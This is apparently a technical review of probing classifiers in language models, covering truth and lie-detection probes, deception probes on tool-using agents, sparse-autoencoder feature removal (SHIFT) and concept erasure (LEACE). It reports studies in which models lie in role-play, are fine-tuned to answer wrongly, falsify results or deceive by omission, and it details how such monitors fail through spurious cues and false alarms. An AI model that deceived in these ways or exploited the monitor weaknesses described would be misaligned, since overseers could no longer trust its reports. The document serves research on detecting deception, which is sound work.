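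Anthropic reports that its new system needs about 1% extra computation, down from 23.7% for its first system. It compares the new refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the first system. A table in *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives 0.073% for the older design on production traffic, so the new design may have reduced refusals much less than the comparison with 0.38% suggests.

Another option is to retrain a little more than a linear probe, as Cunningham and colleagues did in their earlier work on biological weapons. They retrained only the final layer of a large Claude model as a classifier. This is a full layer of the language model, with far more weights than the linear last layer of an image classifier. The resulting classifier performed about as well as a separate model that costs a quarter as much to run as the large one. Retraining two, four, eight or 16 layers brought no clear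 gain over retraining one. Retraining more layers hadn't helped on Waterbirds either, but a shortage of examples is a less likely reason here because the training set was large. The features needed for the task seem to have been available already near the end of the model.

### Baselines and control tasks

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, and different baselines rule out different explanations. A classifier based on word counts shows how well vocabulary alone can solve the task. Researchers should test it on the same unfamiliar datasets as the probe, because the two may perform equally well on familiar data but fail differently elsewhere. Wang and colleagues compared them only on familiar data. If the probe is still clearly more accurate on new datasets, it uses information in the representation that word counts don't capture.

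Probes on the first layer, or on a model with random weights, provide a baseline for measuring how much the trained model's later processing adds to accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the last layer added about two to five percentage points on familiar prompts, a smaller gain than 99% accuracy suggests.

Comparing the probe with the model's own answers is also useful. If the model, when asked, classifies a collection well and the probe doesn't, the information is available to the model and the probe may be reading the wrong feature, token or layer. McKenzie and colleagues also compared their probes with smaller language models fine-tuned on the same data. The probes did better than models with one billion parameters, but the largest prompted models had the best AUC. These comparisons matter more to someone choosing a monitor than whether the probe has found the "true" concept.

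A control task checks how much the probe could have learned by itself. The researcher assigns labels unrelated to the concept by a fixed rule, such as tossing a coin once for each possible first word and giving every prompt that starts with that word the same label. A probe can get new prompts right only by memorizing which words got which label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 99% on harmfulness and 60% on the invented labels has a selectivity of 39 points. If it scored 95% on the invented labels instead, its selectivity would be only 4 points, and its high score on harmfulness would be weak evidence of how the model organizes that concept.

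The check is useful even for linear probes. Wang and colleagues trained their probes on at most 800 prompts, but the vectors in models of this size have thousands of entries. With more entries than examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, so only its accuracy on new prompts is informative.

But a control task can't detect a spurious cue. A probe that recognizes harmful prompts by their phrasing would do well on the real task and badly on the invented labels, and so have high selectivity. Detecting the cue requires prompts whose phrasing suggests the wrong label, such as the harmless questions in XSTest or the hard negatives at Google. The test set should also contain harmful prompts, so that a probe can't score well by labeling every prompt harmless, and the threshold should come from separate data. Reporting AUC with the false alarms and misses at that threshold shows whether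 a failing probe needs a new threshold or new weights.

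## True and false statements: probes that read truth together with grammar

Adding "not" to a simple factual statement reverses its truth but barely changes its wording, so negation is an easy way to check whether a probe detects truth or something that usually accompanies it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried this on probes built with a method that Azaria and Mitchell published the same year, and most of the probes did worse than guessing. The likely cause is a second feature that language models represent alongside truth. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can avoid relying on that feature, but it may still rely on other cues, as probes meant to catch lies often do.

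### Worse than guessing

Levinstein and Herrmann gave Meta's LLaMA 30b short statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. Their probes were small neural networks that took as input the vector for a statement's last word at one of three late layers. They trained the probes on affirmative statements about all topics but one, then tested them on the remaining topic and on negated versions of its statements. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three layers.

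| Test statements | Trained on other topics, affirmative only | Trained also on the affirmative versions of the test statements and on another topic's negations |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0–82.6% | |
| Scientific facts, negated | 37.3–40.8% | 52.6–60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2–76.6% | |
| Companies, negated | 43.1–55.5% | 56.7–62.9% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so a probe that extracted no usable information from them would score about 50%. A score of 37% means the probe used a feature that tends to give the wrong answer on negated statements.

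Adding negated statements to the training data helped surprisingly little, but there were few of them. The test on scientific facts used 550 negated statements and about 16,000 affirmative ones for training. Negations were therefore 3% of the total, a smaller share than the minority groups have in Waterbirds.

### Truth or close association

"The city of Beijing is in China" and "The city of Beijing is not in China" both pair a city with its own country, but only the first statement is true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that a model may represent this "close association" separately from truth. A probe that detected only association would classify every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly.

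The probability of the text is a similar cue. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns a higher probability to "France" than to any other country, although this makes the statement false. The correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability under the model is 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. To test whether probability could explain the success of truth probes, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that states no facts. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where probable statements tend to be false, so the model must also represent something closer to truth.

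In published results, truth probes generalized better when trained on statements together with their opposites. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these results with a classifier that uses only words and short phrases. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the word classifier scored 50% on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, while the probes scored 96% on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 99% on the 70-billion-parameter version.

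In a harder transfer test, the classifiers were trained on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and tested on the same kind of statement with "smaller". The word classifier scored 0%, because a large number in first place makes "larger" statements true and "smaller" statements false. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scored 7%, and the probe on the larger model scored 55%. A smaller model may separate true from false statements within each dataset without a single direction for truth that works in both.

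### The two-direction model

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negations with a model of the representation. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector for a statement is then approximately

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector for statements of that topic and form. The general truth direction, $t_G$, always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction, $t_P$, does so only for affirmative statements and points the opposite way for negated ones.

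| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ | Vector minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | $t_G + t_P$ |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 | $-t_G - t_P$ |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 | $t_G - t_P$ |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | $-t_G + t_P$ |

The product $\tau p$ is +1 whenever the named city is in the named country. For simple statements like these, the second direction therefore behaves just like the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark proposed.

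The simplest linear probe uses the difference between the average vector of the true statements and that of the false ones as its weights. If all the training statements are affirmative, this difference is

$$(\mu + t_G + t_P) - (\mu - t_G - t_P) = 2(t_G + t_P)$$

The probe has learned the sum of the two directions, and nothing in its training data could have separated them. Leaving out the factor of 2, its score for a negated statement, relative to the average, is

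$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot \tau\,(t_G - t_P) = \tau\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

If the direction $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, the probe still ranks true negated statements above false ones, but by a smaller margin. If the lengths are equal, the probe doesn't separate them. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones, which would explain accuracies below 50%.

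All three outcomes occur in real models. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that statements about cities and their negations separate in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and in the same direction in still later layers. The formula gives this sequence if $t_P$ shrinks relative to $t_G$ from layer to layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on affirmative statements that were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward but had an AUC near 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10. This failure disappeared in the middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that generalization to negations depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

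If a share $q$ of the training statements is affirmative, and truth is equally common in both forms, the difference between the averages becomes

$$2\left[t_G + (2q-1)\,t_P\right]$$

With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, $q$ is one half and the second direction cancels. With 97% affirmative statements, as in Levinstein and Herrmann's training data, 93% of it remains. Their probes were nonlinear and read late layers, so the formula applies to them only loosely, but it may explain why a few hundred negations weren't enough. As in the swan example, balancing leaves the cue in the representation, but the probe stops giving it weight.

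### How well the general direction works

Bürger and colleagues tested this mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities, the symbols of chemical elements and the home countries of inventors, and negated each statement by inserting "not". They recorded the vector for the last token at layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart, and estimated the two directions by least squares.

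The researchers tested each topic on directions estimated from the other five. The general direction had an AUC close to 1 for most datasets, both affirmative and negated. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUC near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones. The researchers found a similar pair of directions in five other models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They found no major third direction when they included German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or".

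These two directions account for more than 60% of the variation related to truth, but only about 10% of all the variation in the vectors. A plot of the main directions of variation could therefore miss truth, as the plots by Wang and colleagues may have missed harmfulness.

When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the vectors for statements about cities, a linear classifier could still separate the true statements from the false ones. The classifier was trained on affirmative and negated city statements, and it didn't transfer to other topics. Some features evidently correlate with truth only within a topic, so the researchers trained on equal numbers of statements from each topic.

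Their lie detector measures a statement's position along $t_G$ and along a direction that separates negated from affirmative statements. A logistic regression on these two numbers then classifies the statement as true or false. The second number helps because negated and affirmative statements need slightly different thresholds. The researchers compared the detector with three other methods, all trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.

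| Method | Unseen topics | Replies in role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two-number detector | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference between averages | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression on the whole vector | 94.6% | 79% |
| Contrast-consistent search, which uses no truth labels | 84.8% | 73% |

For the last column, the researchers gave the model scenarios such as selling a house with or without hidden termites. They tested the detectors on 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. Ordinary logistic regression was the best method on unseen topics but much less accurate on these replies, even though its training data were balanced for negation. One explanation, from Marks and Tegmark, is that logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel other features that vary in the training data, and this tilt can become harmful when those features change.

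The role-play test is small, and the model usually lied when it had an incentive to, so a detector could do well by recognizing the incentive. Only six replies were honest despite an incentive. The two-number detector classified 82% of them correctly on average, which is encouraging, but six replies are far too few to settle whether it relies on the incentive. Most of its errors in this test came from the threshold, since the general direction separated the clear lies from the truthful replies almost perfectly.

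Marks and Tegmark also tested whether models use the directions that probes find. They added each probe's direction to LLaMA-2-13B's internal vectors for false statements about Spanish vocabulary, then measured how far the model's output shifted toward "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the output favored "TRUE" as strongly for the false statements as for true ones. For probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the difference between averages scored 0.85 and logistic regression 0.33. The two were about equally accurate as classifiers, so accuracy alone can't identify which direction the model uses.

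This test isn't conclusive either. The difference between averages for likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, even though probes trained on that text detected truth poorly. Probability and truth are almost perfectly correlated for affirmative statements about Spanish vocabulary, so the model's judgment may have changed because of probability rather than truth.

### Models fine-tuned to answer wrongly

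A lie detector is most useful when a model's answer contradicts what the model represents as true. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created this situation in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 tasks, which gave them 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a wrong rule when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for instance, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

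The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer that the model is about to give, so a probe could learn either one and do equally well in training. Only in Bob's prompts do the two come apart. To score the probes, the researchers measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each one closed:

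$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor from one trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the researchers trained it only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75%, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

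Probes on early layers found little signal, those on middle layers usually followed the correct answer, and those on later layers sometimes switched to the model's wrong output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on familiar prompts as it did at its best layer.

The correct answer was still present at the last layer, where a probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 on Alice's prompts. So when a late-layer probe trained on Alice's prompts failed, it was probably because the probe had given weight to the output the model was about to produce.

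In the reverse test, probes trained on Bob's wrong labels also didn't simply follow the model's output on Alice's prompts. The models may therefore represent Bob's answer even when they give the correct one, and a probe trained on people's mistaken labels could learn the mistake.

These models had learned simple errors, mostly through fine-tuning that changes relatively few weights. With full fine-tuning, the share recovered by the best method fell from 76% to 69%. This is some reason to expect probes to do worse on a model whose training changed it more deeply.

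### Finding truth without labels

If human labels may be wrong, could a probe learn truth without them? Burns and colleagues had proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) for this purpose in 2022. It uses pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If the probe assigns them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, training minimizes the average of

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

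The first term penalizes the two probabilities for not adding up to one, and the second keeps the probe from assigning one half to every statement. But a probe can also bring the loss to zero using no information about truth, by assigning 1 to every affirmative statement and 0 to every negated one. Levinstein and Herrmann observed this at the last layer, where their CCS probe gave affirmative statements an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, with an accuracy of 55%. They had standardized the vectors of each form separately to hide the grammar, but this evidently didn't hide it completely.

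Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition. In their experiments, unsupervised methods found whichever feature was most prominent in the representation. The researchers expect future methods to have similar trouble, for instance in distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

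One reply to this objection is that CCS can work when truth is prominent, as its 84.8% accuracy on unseen topics in tests by Bürger and colleagues suggests. Mallen and colleagues also report that CCS probes rarely switched to the model's wrong output, so the method may favor features that don't depend on who is asking. But their other results support the objection. When they trained CCS on all the questions instead of only Alice's easy ones, the share recovered fell from 54% to 15%. When they varied the prompt wording for one model, CCS's share fell from 67% to slightly below zero, while the share for logistic regression on the same pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Varied wording probably makes other features more prominent than truth, and labels help a probe find truth anyway.

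### From false statements to deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied linear probes to deceptive behavior. They trained one probe on true scientific statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and another on role-play in which a character had a reason to tell the truth or to deceive. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues rebuilt these and other published probes to find out which cues the probes rely on.

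The researchers told three language models to play characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected their false answers. The models also answered the same questions truthfully as ordinary assistants. Because one could tell from the instruction before an answer whether the answer was true, the researchers made a second version in which the truthful and false answers followed the same character instruction.

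They also built tests in which truth conflicts with a suspected cue. In the test for obeying instructions, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. The table gives AUCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instruction | Wrong answer obeys the rule |
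|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements, affirmative and negated | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The same statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

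The last two rows show the effects of balancing. The probe in the fifth row was trained on both affirmative and negated statements, which corrects for negation, but it still gives a lot of weight to obedience. For the probe in the last row, von Klinski and colleagues added questions that the model was told to answer incorrectly, so that obeying meant giving a false answer. This repaired the probe without changing the language model, so the representation must already have contained a usable truth feature.

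More data of the same kind didn't improve performance on the obedience test. The fourth probe had the largest training set, with 129,776 replies, but scored lowest of the probes in the table.

The perfect score in the last row is unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, because they designed the training data against that cue. The result with the same character instruction is more informative because the probe had not been trained on these characters. On Gemma 4, one of the other models, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and both other cue tests almost perfectly, but it scored only 0.17 when the answers followed the same character instruction. At least one more cue, which nobody has identified, must affect that score.

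The definition of a lie is also partly a choice. Von Klinski and colleagues call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A probe that follows the flat-earther's beliefs fails their test, but it may be detecting a real feature of the representation. Farquhar and colleagues expected a similar difficulty with simulated characters.

### False alarms in the newest tests

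Like the probe for high-stakes conversations, a deception probe can have a high AUC and still miss many cases when few false alarms are acceptable. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on records of AI agents that use software tools under pressure. The probe for falsified results had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. These false-positive rates are per turn, so a false alarm is more likely in a longer honest run.

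The agents in this test were Gemini models, but the probe read the vectors of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the records. The probe therefore had no access to Gemini's internal representations. A probe on the agent's own vectors might do better.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more favorable results for probes that read the agents' own vectors. The researchers trained the probes on up to 152,980 examples of falsehood and related behavior from 28 families of data. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after misbehavior began than a separate language model did, and more than the agent itself reported when asked. The advantage was smaller when measured by AUC, with the probes ahead on only two of the three largest models.

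Changes in style can also break deception probes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) reports AUCs above 0.96 on clean test sets for Google's Gemma 3 models, but much worse results when the data shift. Training on text in varied styles raised the mean AUC to about 0.98 on styles the probes had not trained on. Probes on larger models had seemed more fragile under ordinary training, but that pattern also disappeared, because the narrow training data had caused it rather than model size.

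Some deception involves no false statement. A seller can say that a car passed its inspection last year and leave out that it failed this year. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models reliably deceive in this way, which leaves a probe for false statements with nothing to detect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate probes for different kinds of deception. Its comparison includes an ideal case in which the best probe for each test set is chosen after seeing the results. An operator who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect can't choose a probe this way.

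### Cues that no one can balance

The algebra for negation also applies to other properties of a statement. If each property adds its own direction to the vector, the difference between averages includes that direction in proportion to how strongly the property correlates with truth in the training data. So a balanced set doesn't need every combination of properties, as long as each property is equally common among true and false statements. This is a realistic goal for negation, style, topic and obedience to instructions.

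But someone first has to think of the property, and it may not be obvious. In the two-direction model, the cue that misleads the probe is whether the things mentioned belong together, not whether the statement contains "not". This cue coincides with truth only when every statement is affirmative.

For other properties, examples that would separate them from truth exist, but no one can label them. Levinstein and Herrmann list features that a probe might learn in place of truth, among them "true and commonly believed" and "true and verifiable". Popular misconceptions can separate truth from common belief. To separate truth from verifiability, a researcher would need true statements that no one can verify, but could not know that they were true. The Waterbirds dataset doesn't have this problem, because anyone who knows birds can label a waterbird in a forest.

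The most relevant evidence on this problem comes from Mallen and colleagues, whose probes recovered 75% of the gap on questions harder than any in their training data. But the researchers also knew the answers to these harder questions, which let them measure the shortfall.

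## Occupations in biographies: removing the cue without balanced data

The repairs described so far all need examples in which the cue and the label disagree, but sometimes there are none. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) set up such a case and repaired the classifier. They found the internal features it relied on, switched off those they judged irrelevant to the task, and refitted the last layer to the same biased data. This worked nearly as well as training on balanced data, but they tested it only on a very small language model and with a cue that is easy to recognize. Later tests of sparse autoencoders, the tool they used, have been much less encouraging.

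The biographies come from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a collection labeled by occupation and gender. Marks and colleagues trained the classifier on only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted occupation perfectly. They tested it on equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and occupation. Methods that give more weight to a classifier's mistakes, like those used for toxic comments, are of little help here because the training data contains no female professors or male nurses.

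The classifier was a logistic regression on the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Its input was the vectors from the model's next-to-last layer, averaged over all the tokens in a biography. The language model stayed frozen.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single entry of a language model's vector usually responds to several unrelated things, so reading the entries one by one tells a person little. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the vector $x$ as a sum of many learned directions:

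$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Researchers call each direction $v_i$ a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it is active. The constant $b$ is the same for every input, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part of the vector that the sum does not reproduce. Training minimizes this error plus a penalty on the total activity, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature then matches a single concept. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders with 64 times as many features as the vector has entries, on about two billion tokens of unlabeled general text. The error term accounted for 1–15% of the variation in the vectors.

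### SHIFT step by step

Marks and colleagues call their method SHIFT, for sparse human-interpretable feature trimming.

1. Train the classifier on the biased biographies.
2. For each autoencoder feature in every layer, estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if the feature were set to zero. Keep those with a large effect. This left 67 features.
3. Have a person judge each feature by reading the passages that activate it most and the words whose probability changes most without it. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to occupation. One of these responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. Among those they kept was a feature that responded to "nurse" and "RN".
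4. Set the 55 features to zero whenever the model reads a biography.
5. Optionally, refit the logistic regression to the same biased biographies with those features still off.

In the swan example, refitting to more pictures of the original kind changed nothing. The last step can help here because most of the gender information has been removed from the representation, which leaves occupation as the main thing that predicts the label.

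The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female and "professor" as male. A classifier that ignored gender would score 50%.

| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then refitted to biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
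| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |
| Keyword baseline | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |

Because the four groups are equal in size, the first two columns imply that the original classifier is right on about 99% of male professors and female nurses, the usual pairings, but only 24.5% of female professors and male nurses. After the full repair, these figures are about 95% and 91%, so a slight dependence on gender remains.

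The keyword baseline needs neither an autoencoder nor balanced data. Marks and colleagues chose 20 words related to the two jobs, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and measured the similarity between each biography's vector and each word's vector. They then trained a classifier on those 20 similarities alone. This closed almost two-thirds of the gap in worst-group accuracy between the original classifier and the one trained on balanced data, compared with 96% for the full SHIFT procedure.

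In the last two rows, the researchers used the balanced set's gender labels to choose what to remove. Choosing features this way gave the same occupation accuracy as human judgment. The 62.9% in the feature row is probably a mistake, because with groups of equal size, another group's accuracy would have to exceed 100%. Removing neurons, which here are the vector entries at various points in the model, repaired the classifier much less, even with the labels. The researchers had planned to have a person judge neurons too, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

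### What survives a perfect cue

Switching off the features raised occupation accuracy by 27 points before anyone refitted the classifier. Its weights must therefore already have used occupation to some extent, but gender had outweighed it. This is unusually direct evidence of an underweighted core feature, because the researchers changed only the representation, not the last layer.

Pythia had already learned about nurses and professors from general text, so the perfect cue could not keep it from learning the core feature. The same was true of the probes for harmful requests. The classifier trained on balanced data confirms that occupation was decodable all along. The result doesn't show whether these features would survive if the whole model were fine-tuned on a perfect cue.

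Gender is also an easy cue to spot. Many of the 67 features detected gendered pronouns or names. Marks and colleagues had built the biased dataset, so they knew the cue when they judged the features, although the method doesn't require this. A fairer test would use judges who don't know the cue. A radiologist would probably recognize a feature for chest drains, but a feature for some quirk of an X-ray machine might look meaningless or even medically relevant.

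The researchers have a harder case in mind, in which people train a model by rating its answers. "The rater approves" and "the answer is good" may then predict the reward equally well. Someone using SHIFT wouldn't need labels that separate the two, but would have to tell features for one from features for the other. To do that, they would need to understand the difference and recognize it in a list of text passages.

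The method also depends on how well the autoencoder divides up the representation. Machine learning researchers rated the interpretability of the most influential units in this task on a 100-point scale, giving the autoencoder features an average of 81.5 and the neurons 36.0. A cue in the error term, or spread over hundreds of features, would be much harder to remove.

### Erasing gender with linear algebra

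If the cue is known and labeled, a simpler option is to remove it from the representation with a formula. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, does this while changing the vectors as little as possible. It relies on a theorem that if every class of a concept has the same average vector, no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess, and that the converse also holds.

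One direction of the proof uses the fact that the usual losses are convex, so a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's average vector. If men and women have the same average vector, the classifier gives both averages the same score, and it can do no better than a classifier that gives everyone that score.

The edited vector is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

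where $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix $W$ rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the part that varies with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, this removes a single direction.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT vectors of biographies from the same collection. Afterward, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly predicted their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the profession classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. A classifier can evidently still predict profession correctly more often for one gender than the other, even if no linear classifier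 can detect gender across the whole dataset.

LEACE would also fail on the biased biographies that Marks and colleagues used. Every woman in them is a nurse and every man a professor, so making the two genders' averages equal makes the two occupations' averages equal too. No linear classifier could then learn the occupations from those biographies. Using LEACE would require gender labels on other texts, where gender and occupation don't coincide.

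### When the gender probe uses occupation

Older erasure methods train a probe to predict the cue and remove the direction it learns. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that such a probe can put weight on the core feature even when the cue's features are enough to predict the cue perfectly. Erasing the probe's direction then damages the core feature.

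They illustrate the problem with a representation that has one entry for profession and one for gender. The numbers below are a worked example based on that illustration. The profession entry is +1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor. The gender entry is positive for a woman and negative for a man, and its magnitude increases with the number of gendered words in the biography.

| Biography | Occupation entry | Gender entry | Occupation entry after erasure | Answer after erasure |
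|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse, few gendered words | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | nurse |
| Female nurse, many gendered words | 1 | 2 | −0.32 | professor |
| Male nurse | 1 | −2 | 1.60 | nurse |
| Female professor | −1 | 2 | −1.60 | professor |
| Male professor, few gendered words | −1 | −0.5 | −0.40 | professor |
| Male professor, many gendered words | −1 | −2 | 0.32 | nurse |

The sign of the gender entry alone identifies every person's gender. But a maximum-margin probe also places its boundary as far as possible from the closest examples. With the gender entry alone, the closest are the two people with few gendered words, at a distance of 0.5. Both fit the usual pairing, so their occupation is a further clue to their gender. The maximum-margin probe therefore gives occupation some weight too, and its direction, $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, doubles the smallest distance to 1.

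Erasing this direction replaces each vector $z$ with $z - (u \cdot z)\,u$, so the new occupation entry is

$$0.64 \times \text{occupation} - 0.48 \times \text{gender}$$

Before the erasure, a classifier that used only the occupation entry classified all six people correctly, regardless of gender. After the erasure, it misclassifies two of them because of their gender. Refitting can't fully fix this, because the erasure has put all six people on a single line, where no threshold separates the nurses from the professors. A second round of erasure would remove that line too, leaving no information to classify them with.

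Iterative nullspace projection, the standard method of this kind, runs many rounds of erasure. Kumar and colleagues tested it on classifiers that didn't use the cue at all, because every training example had the same value of the cue. A sound method should leave such a classifier unchanged. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the cue, accuracy fell to chance whenever the cue and the label were correlated in the data used for erasure. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the cue, accuracy fell below 60%.

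Stopping the erasure early doesn't avoid the damage. On synthetic sentences where the cue matched the label 80% of the time, accuracy began to fall after several rounds. By then, changing only the cue moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before erasure. A common test of whether a network uses a concept is to erase the concept and see whether accuracy drops. In these experiments accuracy dropped even though the classifier had never used the concept, which undermines the test.

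LEACE is gentler because it needs only one edit. To erase parts of speech from BERT's vectors, it removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 and still didn't finish the job. But correlation causes trouble for LEACE as well. Suppose the occupation entry $o$ and the gender entry $g$ are each +1 or −1, equally often, with correlation $\rho$. The formula then sets the gender entry to zero and changes the occupation entry to

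$$o - \rho g$$

If 95% of people fit the usual pairing, $\rho$ is 0.9. A female nurse then has an occupation entry of 0.1 and a male nurse has 1.9. The averages for all women and all men are equal, as the theorem requires, but women and men in the same job have very different entries. This may partly explain why the gap between men and women grew again after refitting.

LEACE leaves occupation untouched when $\rho$ is zero and removes it completely when $\rho$ is one, so it is safest on data where the cue is already balanced. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes removing a concept across the whole dataset from removing it within each class of the task. Removing gender within each occupation would protect occupation here, but it requires examples of both genders in each occupation, which the biased biographies lack.

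SHIFT partly avoids the problem because its features come from general text, where gender and these two jobs are far from perfectly correlated. Its features can still mix concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) reports that activations for different concepts overlap within some autoencoder features, so switching off such a feature completely can affect a concept that someone wanted to keep.

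### Later tests of sparse autoencoders

If autoencoder features match real concepts, a probe built from a few of them should be less likely to pick up accidental cues. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification datasets, mainly with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For each dataset, they selected the features whose average activity differed most between the classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with ordinary ones when data were plentiful, scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled. Adding the autoencoder probes to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results in any of these conditions.

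The autoencoder probes also often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on eight datasets where the test prompts differed from the training prompts. To see whether spurious features were to blame, Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to SHIFT on three of the datasets. One language model described each probe's eight features, and another ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two datasets. On the third it apparently lowered it by 0.077. (The text says "increases", but concludes that the task needs all eight features.)

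These changes were much smaller than the losses on the new prompts, so spurious features were not the main problem. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. A person reading its description, "mentions of living rooms", would have judged it relevant. Human judgment can remove irrelevant features, but it may not catch a relevant one that is too narrow.

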